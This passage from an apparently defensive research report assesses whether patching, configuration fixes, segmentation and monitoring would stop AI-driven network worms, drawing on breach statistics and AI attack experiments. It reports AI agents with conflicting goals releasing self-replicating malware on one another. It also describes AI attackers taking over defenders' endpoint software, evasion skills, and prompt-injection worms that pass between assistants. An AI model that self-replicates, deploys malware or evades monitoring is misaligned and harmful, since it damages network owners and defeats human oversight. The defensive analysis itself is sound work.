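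| Where the planted route used a published flaw | Hosts | Takeovers | Share of takeovers | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the foothold | 10 | 106 | 31% | 35% |
| Only in the privilege escalation | 5 | 53 | 16% | 34% |
| Nowhere | 18 | 178 | 53% | 33% |

These counts come from matching Guan and colleagues' published list of planted weaknesses against their results for each host. More than half of the takeovers happened on hosts where no patch for a published flaw would have closed the planted route. This is the experiment's most useful number for anyone who takes the slogan to mean that installing every available patch won't stop the worm.

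The 53% figure is poor evidence of how common hosts that patches can't protect are in real companies. The worm succeeded in about a third of its attempts in every group, so the figure mostly reflects how many hosts of each kind the researchers built. They chose the mix to test whether the worm could adapt a known exploit and whether it could devise an attack with no exploit to copy. With 25 hosts that patches could protect and 8 that they couldn't, the share would probably have been about a quarter.

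If FakeCorp's owner had installed every patch and nothing else had changed, the worm would have taken over about 12 hosts per run instead of about 22. The true figure could be higher, because the worm made 459 of its 996 attempts, or about 31 per run, on the 15 patchable hosts. If it had given up on them quickly, it could have spent that time on the other 18. But it might also have kept attacking flaws that were no longer there, leaving it less time for the rest.

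Patching would also have kept the worm out of some of the machines it used to spread further. Three of the five hosts that counted as having a GPU had a published flaw in the planted route, and those three account for 39 of the 56 takeovers of GPU hosts. Because the worm has to steal its computing power, losing them could matter more than one would expect from the overall numbers.

Patches would have done less to protect passwords. Guan and colleagues name three hosts that stored passwords the worm had to crack and reuse on three others. The hosts that stored the passwords had no published flaws, but all three ran badly written web applications. Correcting those applications would have closed the planted routes behind 49 takeovers, 18 on these hosts and 31 on the machines their passwords opened.

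### Counting every kind of repair

On ten of the 18 hosts that patches could not protect, the worm's foothold was a flaw in the code of an application or device. One web application, for example, ran commands that visitors typed into it, and a camera had a fixed access key built into its software. A developer could correct mistakes like these. On the other eight, the foothold was a bad setting or credential, such as a default password or a service that anyone on the network could use, which an administrator could correct. The worm took over hosts in the first group 88 times and hosts in the second 90 times.

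Most of the planted routes had two steps, so there was often a choice of repairs. For example, the worm got into Draco, a server running an old version of the website software Drupal, through a flaw from 2018. It then gained administrator control because an ordinary account was allowed to run a text editor as administrator. A patch would have stopped the first step, and changing the account's permissions would have stopped the second.

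Sorting all 33 hosts in this way gives a rough idea of what each kind of repair could have achieved:

| Repairs made on every host | Takeovers whose planted route this breaks | Takeovers where the worm would not even get a foothold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches for published flaws | 159 (47%) | 106 (31%) |
| Corrected settings and passwords | 205 (61%) | 110 (33%) |
| Both | 297 (88%) | 216 (64%) |
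| Both, plus corrected application and device code | 337 (100%) | 309 (92%) |

The last column is the safer guide, since the worm does not strictly need administrator control to copy itself. It stops at 92% because the researchers handed the worm a working login for three of the hosts, and no repair takes back a login that an attacker already has. (Changing the password would, if the owner knew.)

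An administrator who corrected settings and passwords but installed no patches would therefore have closed more of the planted routes than one who only installed every patch. This comparison depends on the researchers' choice of weaknesses, but the benefit of combining the two kinds of repair depends on it less. Patches alone leave 53% of the takeovers possible, and adding ordinary administrative work cuts that to 12%.

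Some weaknesses that now need another kind of fix could also become patchable. If somebody reported the camera's built-in key to its maker, the maker could release an update, and the general weakness would become a published flaw with a patch. If all four connected devices were counted this way, patches would have broken the routes behind 209 takeovers, or 62%. This doesn't apply to a company's own web application, because nobody outside the company will issue an update for it.

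All these figures assume that the worm finds no way into a host except the planted one. This assumption favors the defender on the older systems.

Releasing patches faster would have made little difference to most of the patchable hosts. Twelve of the 15, which account for 118 takeovers, had flaws from 2023 or earlier, and patches had been available for more than two years before the experiment. Only the other three, with 41 takeovers, had flaws so new that an owner might reasonably not have patched them yet.

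### How real breaches begin

The best public figures on how attackers get into real organisations come from two annual reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a US telecoms company, collects the cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, and classifies them all using the same terms. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% began with the abuse of credentials.

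Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives almost the same share for exploited flaws, 32%. Mandiant, a Google company, investigates break-ins for clients and based its figures on more than 500,000 hours of that work in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 9% of cases. The percentages cover only investigations in which Mandiant identified how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

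The footholds planted on FakeCorp included published flaws on 10 of 33 hosts, or 30%. The close match with the real-world figures is a coincidence, because many real attackers start by tricking somebody, by email or over the phone, and the Toronto worm never tried to. Without those cases, exploited flaws outnumber stolen credentials by more than two to one in Verizon's figures and more than three to one in Mandiant's. Most of the exploited flaws Verizon counts were in products from outside vendors, the kind of flaw a patch can remove. On this evidence, patching would matter more on a real network than on FakeCorp.

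It is harder to tell how many breaches begin with misconfiguration. Verizon's figures for how breaches begin exclude insider misuse and staff mistakes, and it counts misconfigurations as mistakes. Mandiant doesn't list misconfiguration among the leading ways in either. Attackers do exploit bad settings, though, and the totals probably include some of those cases under other names. Verizon writes that many of the year's publicised break-ins through cloud suppliers resulted from missing multifactor authentication, passwords and keys that nobody had changed, or accounts with too many permissions. An investigator could record such a break-in under stolen credentials.

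The credentials figure also depends on how Verizon counts cases. This year Verizon added a category for attackers who talk a victim into helping them, which took some cases away from credential abuse. By last year's definition, the share would have been 16%. The share is 39% when Verizon counts credential abuse at any stage of a breach instead of only at the start.

That 39% is the better comparison for a worm, because a worm does most of its work inside the network. FakeCorp's worm started on the internal network and had to get from one machine to the next. Human intruders in that position often use logins they have found, as NotPetya did. So published flaws probably matter most at the edge of a network and passwords matter more within it, though neither report measures this directly.

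The mix also varies by industry. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with an exploited flaw, compared with 20% in healthcare. Patching everything would therefore have closed almost twice as large a share of the ways in for manufacturers as for healthcare organizations.

The attackers in both reports were mostly people. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says the firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". If tailoring an attack to an ordinary company's login page used to take more work than it was worth, the records would show few such attacks, even if many login pages were insecure. The 2025 figures may therefore understate how often a worm like this one would get in without using a published flaw.

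Verizon analysed data from Anthropic on 793 people or groups that the company had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. When they sought help getting into a system, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Across all stages of an attack, most of the techniques they asked for were already familiar, and 55 known malicious programs used the typical one. The Toronto worm also relied on old methods. But the data only cover attackers whom Anthropic caught, which excludes anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

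### How soon attackers use a flaw

Attackers keep using old flaws for years. Verizon looked at 1,526 flaws in the US government's catalogue of flaws under active attack and found recent activity against 991 of them. Attackers targeted nearly half of those almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Four in five of this last group dated from before 2024, so owners had had about two years to patch them.

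The most recent figures for new flaws are in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to that list in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, when few owners could have known there was anything to repair. That share was down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

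Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, gives a much more alarming figure. It puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before there is a patch or a public warning. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, and an average and a median can differ enormously even for the same set. If attackers use one flaw 400 days before its disclosure and four others 5, 60, 80 and 220 days after it, the average is minus seven days and the median is 60. A negative average shows that some zero-days stay secret for a long time, but not that owners are usually too late.

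An owner may have much less time to patch than the median of 80 days suggests. Garrity found that attackers had begun using roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. An owner who patches monthly may not fix these in time. The real gap between publication and attack is also shorter than the measured one, because an attack is counted only when somebody notices and reports it.

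### How soon owners patch

Owners got slower at fixing flaws in 2025. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the government catalogue, the ones they have most reason to patch. They completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The 43-day figure covers only flaws that organisations had finished patching, which leaves out most flaws. Comparing it with Garrity's 80 days therefore suggests too strongly that patches usually arrive in time.

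A better measure is how long each flaw stays on each machine after a scanner finds it. Verizon had more than a billion such records. After a week, between 60% and 70% of the flaws were still there, and this hardly changed from year to year, however much organisations invested in patching. In the 2025 data, 35% remained after 28 days. The share then levelled off at about 9%, which Verizon doesn't expect anyone to repair soon.

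Suppose a new flaw affects every host on a network, each host can reach ten others, and the worm always succeeds where the patch is missing. By the percentages above, about 65% of hosts would still be open a week after disclosure, so each host infected in an outbreak starting then would infect about 6.5 others. If the outbreak started four weeks after disclosure, the number would be 3.5. It would fall to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out, only when patching had reached its long tail, with 9% of hosts open.

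So patching at the usual speed would eventually stop such an outbreak, but it would take much longer than a month. In the example, every host has the flaw, which makes the worm harder to stop, and the worm has no other way in, which makes it easier. The records pool many organisations, and a well-run one would patch faster than the pooled figures. But the records come only from organisations that scan for flaws, and those that don't are probably slower.

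The Toronto worm spread slowly, but most organisations would barely have started patching by the time it had infected half of its network. An owner who finished patching in three days would have been much better off, because at its average pace the worm would have infected about ten of the 33 hosts by then.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws, as Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. These are flaws that are exposed, that attackers are already using, that suit automated attacks, and that give an attacker full control. Agencies got 180 days, until early December 2026, to meet the new deadlines.

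The order fits how most attackers behave but is less suited to a worm that is already inside a network. Flaws that an intruder can use only after logging in to a machine may not count as exposed, yet the worm used such flaws on five FakeCorp hosts. If an agency puts off patching a flaw because nobody is attacking it yet, a worm that can read about the flaw could still use it.

Bad settings and weak passwords take even longer to fix than missing patches. Verizon reports that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak-password and excessive-permission problems in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers. That sample was small, at 354, and covered suppliers' cloud accounts, not office servers. In a sample of 7,513 cases of missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, half were resolved in about a month, but 32% looked likely to linger.

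This weakens the argument that owners can simply fix whatever patches don't cover. They can change a password without waiting for a software maker, yet doing so takes them longer than patching. One reason may be that nobody sends out an alert about such problems. A published flaw has a name, a severity score and often a deadline, while an account with too many rights looks just like one that needs them. Verizon makes a similar point about cloud services, which have so many separate permissions that it is hard to tell which are excessive.

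### Three flaws from the spring of 2026

The race between patching and attack went very differently for the three newest flaws on FakeCorp. One was in Marimo, a Python program, whose makers disclosed it on 8 April 2026. It let anyone who could connect to the program run commands without logging in. Guan and colleagues cite the security firm Sysdig, which found attackers exploiting the flaw within ten hours of disclosure.

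No ordinary patching schedule is fast enough when the first attack comes ten hours after disclosure, and neither is CISA's three-day limit. If the disclosure comes in the evening, attacks may begin before staff are back at work. But the first attack doesn't hit every copy of the program, and most owners who patched within a day or two were probably in time. Those whose copy wasn't reachable from the internet had longer, unless an intruder was already inside their network.

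Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of Linux that had been in almost every major version since 2017, became public on 29 April. The makers of Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions, announced fixes the next day. Attackers did go on to use the flaw, but owners who updated promptly had a good chance of protecting their machines in time.

Prompt patching did not help at first against Dirty Frag, a pair of linked flaws disclosed in May, because the exploit came out before most of the patches. The exploit also succeeds nearly every time, whereas earlier attacks of this type often depended on lucky timing. The Toronto worm took control of the Dirty Frag host in 15 of 17 attempts, compared with 13 of 23 for Copy Fail and 13 of 27 for Marimo.

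Owners could still have acted against Dirty Frag while they waited for a patch. On FakeCorp, the worm had to log in with a reused password before it could exploit the flaw, so a different password would have closed the planted route on the first day. The same was true of Copy Fail. On the Marimo host, an administrator could have withdrawn an ordinary account's permission to run Python with full rights. The worm would still have got a foothold, but it could not have gained full control by that route.

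Guan and colleagues only project that a worm could use new flaws within hours. In the Marimo case, attackers were observed using a new flaw within ten hours, without an AI worm. If people can already move that fast, an automated worm might not shorten the time to the first attack by much, but it could shorten the time from the first attack to the thousandth.

### More flaws than anyone can patch

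Garrity found 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before. The number of flaws that attackers were known to have used grew by only 10%, so newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Counts of published flaws are a rough measure of danger because they can rise sharply when reporting practices change, even if the software doesn't. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks these counts, notes that reporting practices vary a lot between organisations. The Linux developers, for instance, gained the right to register their own flaws in February 2024 and began listing thousands of bug fixes that would previously have gone uncounted.

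AI accounts for part of the growth. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). That is about the same rate as for all flaws, so attackers do not seem to favor the ones AI finds. These flaws still add to the number that need patches, and many more may be on the way. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published flaws by the time of Garrity's analysis. Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, but the others will need patches, which owners will then have to install.

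Verizon's figures suggest that owners were falling behind before most of this arrived. In 2025 the typical organisation had 16 flaws from the government catalogue to deal with, up from 11 in 2024. Organisations repaired 63.7 million instances of these flaws before the government had listed them, 30% more than in the previous year. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share repaired that early fell from 17% to 12%.

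The 1.4% is encouraging for owners with too much to patch, because an owner who could pick out the right flaws could ignore nearly all the others. Verizon suggests choosing flaws by how recently they were attacked. In its data on about 1,000 flaws over six years, the chance that attackers would return to a flaw halved within a month of the last known attack. It roughly halved again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year without attacks, a flaw was about as unlikely to be used as one that nobody had ever exploited.

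That works because attackers have limited time. They have to write each exploit and maintain the servers that search for victims, so they concentrate on a few flaws at a time. Verizon acknowledges that this is an assumption, and that AI tools for finding flaws and writing exploits "could upend" it. A worm that writes its own attack code would be such a tool, and it might make many of the 98.6% that attackers now leave alone worth trying.

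Nobody knows how many published flaws a worm could exploit. Many are minor, can be exploited only in unusual circumstances, or affect programs that hardly anyone runs. The researchers chose FakeCorp's flaws largely from those that attackers had already used, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the others would work. Until somebody tests a worm on a random sample of published flaws, it is sensible to use recent attacks to decide what to patch first, but doubtful that they show which flaws an owner can safely leave unpatched.

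### When the update does the damage

Patching faster is risky because updates sometimes break things. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for its endpoint detection software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

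In those 78 minutes, the CrowdStrike update disabled far more computers than WannaCry did. The update contained new rules for recognising attacks rather than a patch, but the danger is the same whenever a company sends new code to all of its machines at once. It also came from the kind of software that people recommend to protect unpatched machines.

Administrators usually install an update on a few machines first and check that they still work before updating the rest. How long they should wait depends on the flaw. Garrity's figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the first half of 2026, and attackers are known to have used about 200 of them, or 0.6%, within a month of publication. A few days of testing therefore adds very little risk for a flaw picked at random, but those days may be the most dangerous ones if attackers are already using the flaw.

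An owner who can't accept either risk can sometimes avoid both by switching off the affected program, or blocking access to it, until the patch has been tested. This is much easier for a programming notebook like Marimo than for the core of Linux, which nobody can switch off without switching off the machine.

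## Whether network limits and monitoring stop AI attackers

Blocking access to a vulnerable program until its patch is ready works only if the block holds. The Toronto researchers never tested their worm against network limits or monitoring, but other AI attackers have faced both.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results from AISI's hardest network so far. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two other simulated networks. In both projects, the attackers had to take control of machines but did not have to copy themselves onto them, so they were closer to human intruders than to worms.

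| Simulated network | Limits inside the network | Who was defending | Where the AI started | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FakeCorp (Guan and colleagues) | None | Nobody | One machine on the internal network | 70% of hosts taken over on average |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Three separately administered zones | Automatic endpoint protection, with nobody responding | One machine with no login, plus unintended access to internal services | Two newer OpenAI models won every completed run |
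| Enterprise network (Balassone and colleagues) | Several segments | An AI defender, responding live | One entry point | Attacker won all 10 runs |
| Military network (Balassone and colleagues) | Several segments | An AI defender, responding live | One entry point | Defender won or drew all 10 runs |

### A hardened network with nobody responding

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The zones for corporate work, network management and research each had their own administrators, so control of one did not automatically give control of the next. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI planted no weaknesses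 for the models to find. The models had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in 12 straight runs only about 3% of the time. The results are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others, because every run attacked the same one.

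An error in the router's setup also helped the models. AISI meant them to break into outward-facing machines first, but the error let them immediately reach protected internal services and the servers that control Windows accounts. The Toronto researchers had made a similar error in one of their own firewall rules. Two teams of specialists therefore got network limits slightly wrong in experiments where those limits mattered. AISI would have to repeat the test with the router corrected to show whether the models could have crossed the outer barrier.

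Specialists had designed and reviewed Zero Energy to be secure, but the models still found a route. An owner who hopes to remove every way into a network therefore can't assume that none remains just because experts haven't found one.

Zero Energy's systems, though, had no updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were missing at least two months of patches when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored logins, because they worked badly on its simulated machines. So the test doesn't show that the models would have beaten a network with every patch and protection in place.

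Hardening probably did stop GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders or defensive tools, and attackers started with access to it. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol came later and could presumably have done the same, yet it never solved Zero Energy.

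A worm like Toronto's could not carry either of the models that solved it, because they run on OpenAI's systems. Those models also have safeguards, which AISI disabled for the test. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. If the 2025 lag held, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about May and September 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jumps of 2026. A model that capable also might not fit on one GPU.

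The test did not show whether monitoring would stop an AI attacker when someone is there to respond. The automatic endpoint protection did not stop either model, but no person or AI was there to act on an alert. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a team on duty around the clock might have noticed something in time to act. A team that leaves at five and returns at nine is away for 16 hours, so GPT-6.2 Astra could often start and finish in one night. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

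### AI attackers against AI defenders

Balassone and colleagues used another AI model to respond to the attacker. Each run lasted about six hours. For the first 30 minutes, the defender was alone on the network and could change passwords and tighten firewall rules. Afterwards it watched the alerts from endpoint and network monitoring, and it could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work.

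The attackers won every run on the enterprise network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time, but never won on the military network. Who won did not depend on which group the attacker imitated or which model defended.

The difference in results may come from the networks. Balassone and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take full control of an enterprise network and about 48 hours to do the same on a military network that joined two organisations. If the networks in the new study were similar, five and a half hours would have been enough to take over the enterprise network but not the military one, even without a defender. The researchers argue that more time would not have changed the result, because the attackers on the military network ran out of routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. But every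 run had a defender, so the study cannot separate the defender's effect from the layout's. It also used only two networks, so its twenty runs are closer to two independent results than to twenty.

This modestly supports the view that a network's layout can delay an AI attacker, at least for several hours. The results for live defence are less encouraging. On the enterprise network, an AI defender with a head start and proper monitoring tools lost all ten times. In the group's earlier experiments, adding an AI defender had cut attackers' success by 0% to 55%, depending on the set-up.

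In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's own endpoint management software and used it to control other machines. This software needs high privileges on every host it manages, so it carries the same risk as a management machine that can reach every zone. A network owner who installs it to catch a worm has to protect it better than almost anything else on the network.

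Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also doubts that AI defenders are ready. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his warning that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and that automated defences will struggle to keep pace. A human team might do better than the AI defenders in these runs, since people know which activity is normal in their own organisation, but it would be slower.

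### Stolen logins and hiding

How much an AI attacker can do depends heavily on whether it starts with a working login. *The Offensive Frontier*, from the consulting firm Booz Allen, describes testing models with and without one on a live Windows network. With a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Without a login, Mythos still broke in from outside, but every other model failed, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

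Booz Allen gave credit only for actions that appeared in network traffic, system logs or intrusion-detection sensors, so every step that counted left a record that a defender could in principle have found. This is only limited support for monitoring, because the method could not count steps that left no record, and it is easier to find evidence of an attack afterwards than to pick it out of a day's ordinary traffic. The score measures how far a model got and does not show whether a security team could have stopped it.

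The Toronto researchers deliberately left hiding out of their worm, but newer models seem to have some of the skill that a stealthy worm would need. Irregular, Dan Lahav's company, used a set of 22 short tasks covering evasion, attacks on networks and finding flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once, so it failed every attempt on at most two of the evasion tasks. But "at least once" is a generous standard for hiding, since a single failure may alert the security team.

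### Attacks on real organisations

Security teams vary more in practice than in simulations. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes attacks by the US cybersecurity agency's red teams, authorised testers who behave like real intruders. They gained control of the central Windows systems at both organisations. One security team detected and contained the first intrusion, and the other noticed nothing. The exercises tested the organisations rather than AI, and two cases are far too few to give a detection rate. But they show that the "normal" defences Michael Agee thought might hinder the Toronto worm can include a security team that misses an entire break-in.

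The best evidence about AI-driven attacks outside laboratories comes from the NCSC. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported intruders using AI software written for authorised security testing. Attackers were pairing it with cheap open-weight models, or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC most often saw a tool called Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

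These attacks resemble the Toronto worm in several ways. According to the NCSC, the tools search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run, and none of the weaknesses they exploit is new. The agency also says the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which supports Agee and Forrester. However, it warns that future tools may be stealthier, and its sample is biased towards noisy attacks because organisations report only the attacks they notice.

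The NCSC added that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A week later, AISI announced that two models had beaten a network that followed many such practices. The findings are compatible because the criminals were mostly using cheaper models on familiar weaknesses, while AISI used some of the strongest models available with their safeguards off. Good practice can therefore work against most current attackers but fail against the models some of them may have in a year or so.

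Credentials matter in real cases too. Martin's September article says AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed logins.

By 3 November 2026, the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks had not shown up in every measure. Martin (2026) wrote that day in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had yet to see exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Attackers may have been using AI to do more of their existing work without yet exploiting many more flaws.

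After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC, which had reviewed the network's design, recommended both limiting access and patching faster. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that the progress of the best models changes every organisation's risk calculation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

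### Whether an AI-driven worm has spread outside a laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a worm that uses an AI model to work out its attacks spreading outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues state that their prototype never left its contained network. Anthropic's October experiments also took place under controlled conditions, and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) says that they do not demonstrate such a worm in the wild.

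Press coverage has confused this history. Mousicos credits the Anthropic report with first identifying AI worms. But the Toronto paper came out four months earlier, and Zhou and Freeman cite it as having already shown one.

The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. A victim who found a few infected machines might mistake the worm for an ordinary intrusion, especially if the model was running elsewhere. Some parts of such a worm are already in use. Balassone and colleagues report that Google's threat researchers have identified at least five malware families, linked to Russian military hackers and others, that use language models to write or disguise code while running. Such malware is a worm only if it also spreads by itself.

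An attacker can now start from one of the tools in the NCSC's warning, which survey networks and attack them. The attacker would mainly have to add the routines for copying the tool and for setting up a model on captured GPUs. That work may not be trivial, but it is less than building a worm from scratch.

AI agents have also produced self-copying malware without setting out to build a worm. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The copies had conflicting goals for rewriting a shared program in another programming language, and they released self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic says it designed the test to mirror behaviour it had seen in real use. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents in real use had released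 malware, since the test was about how agents treat one another when their goals conflict.

A second type of "AI worm" attacks AI assistants instead of hosts. Someone hides an instruction in an email or document telling any assistant that reads it to pass it on to others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* separates controlled demonstrations of this from evidence of uncontrolled spread on the internet. Patching a server doesn't stop a message that the assistant is supposed to read, and a firewall that permits email will usually let it through. Limiting what the assistant may do without approval helps more. An assistant that can only draft text may still carry the instruction, but it can't delete files or change passwords.

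People can also use AI to help write an ordinary worm. The finished worm needs no model and may look like any other, so it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed. Worms have already spread through shared software packages, but that method does not need a model either.

Halstead and Righetti study this danger, particularly AI that helps more people write exploits as powerful as the one behind WannaCry. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused about $100 billion. They asked experts and forecasters to imagine AI that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such an exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

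Patching still works well against this type of worm once a patch exists, and history loosely supports this. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems, and that better security has since made this much harder. Patching was only part of that improvement, but defenders made large worms rare without making every computer secure.

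### Follow-up work in Toronto

Guan and colleagues posted their preprint on 2 June 2026. On their project page, they said they were turning to countermeasures that could detect and defend against similar worms. Their test network is well suited to running the same attacker against the same hosts with and without each defence, a comparison that the AISI and Alias Robotics experiments lack.

A first experiment would only need to compare the flat network with a segmented one, each with and without someone responding to alerts. Running each of these four versions 15 times, for a week each time, would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, or four weeks on the laboratory's 30 GPUs. Renting the GPUs at $2 an hour would cost about $40,000, or less if the defenders caught the worm early.
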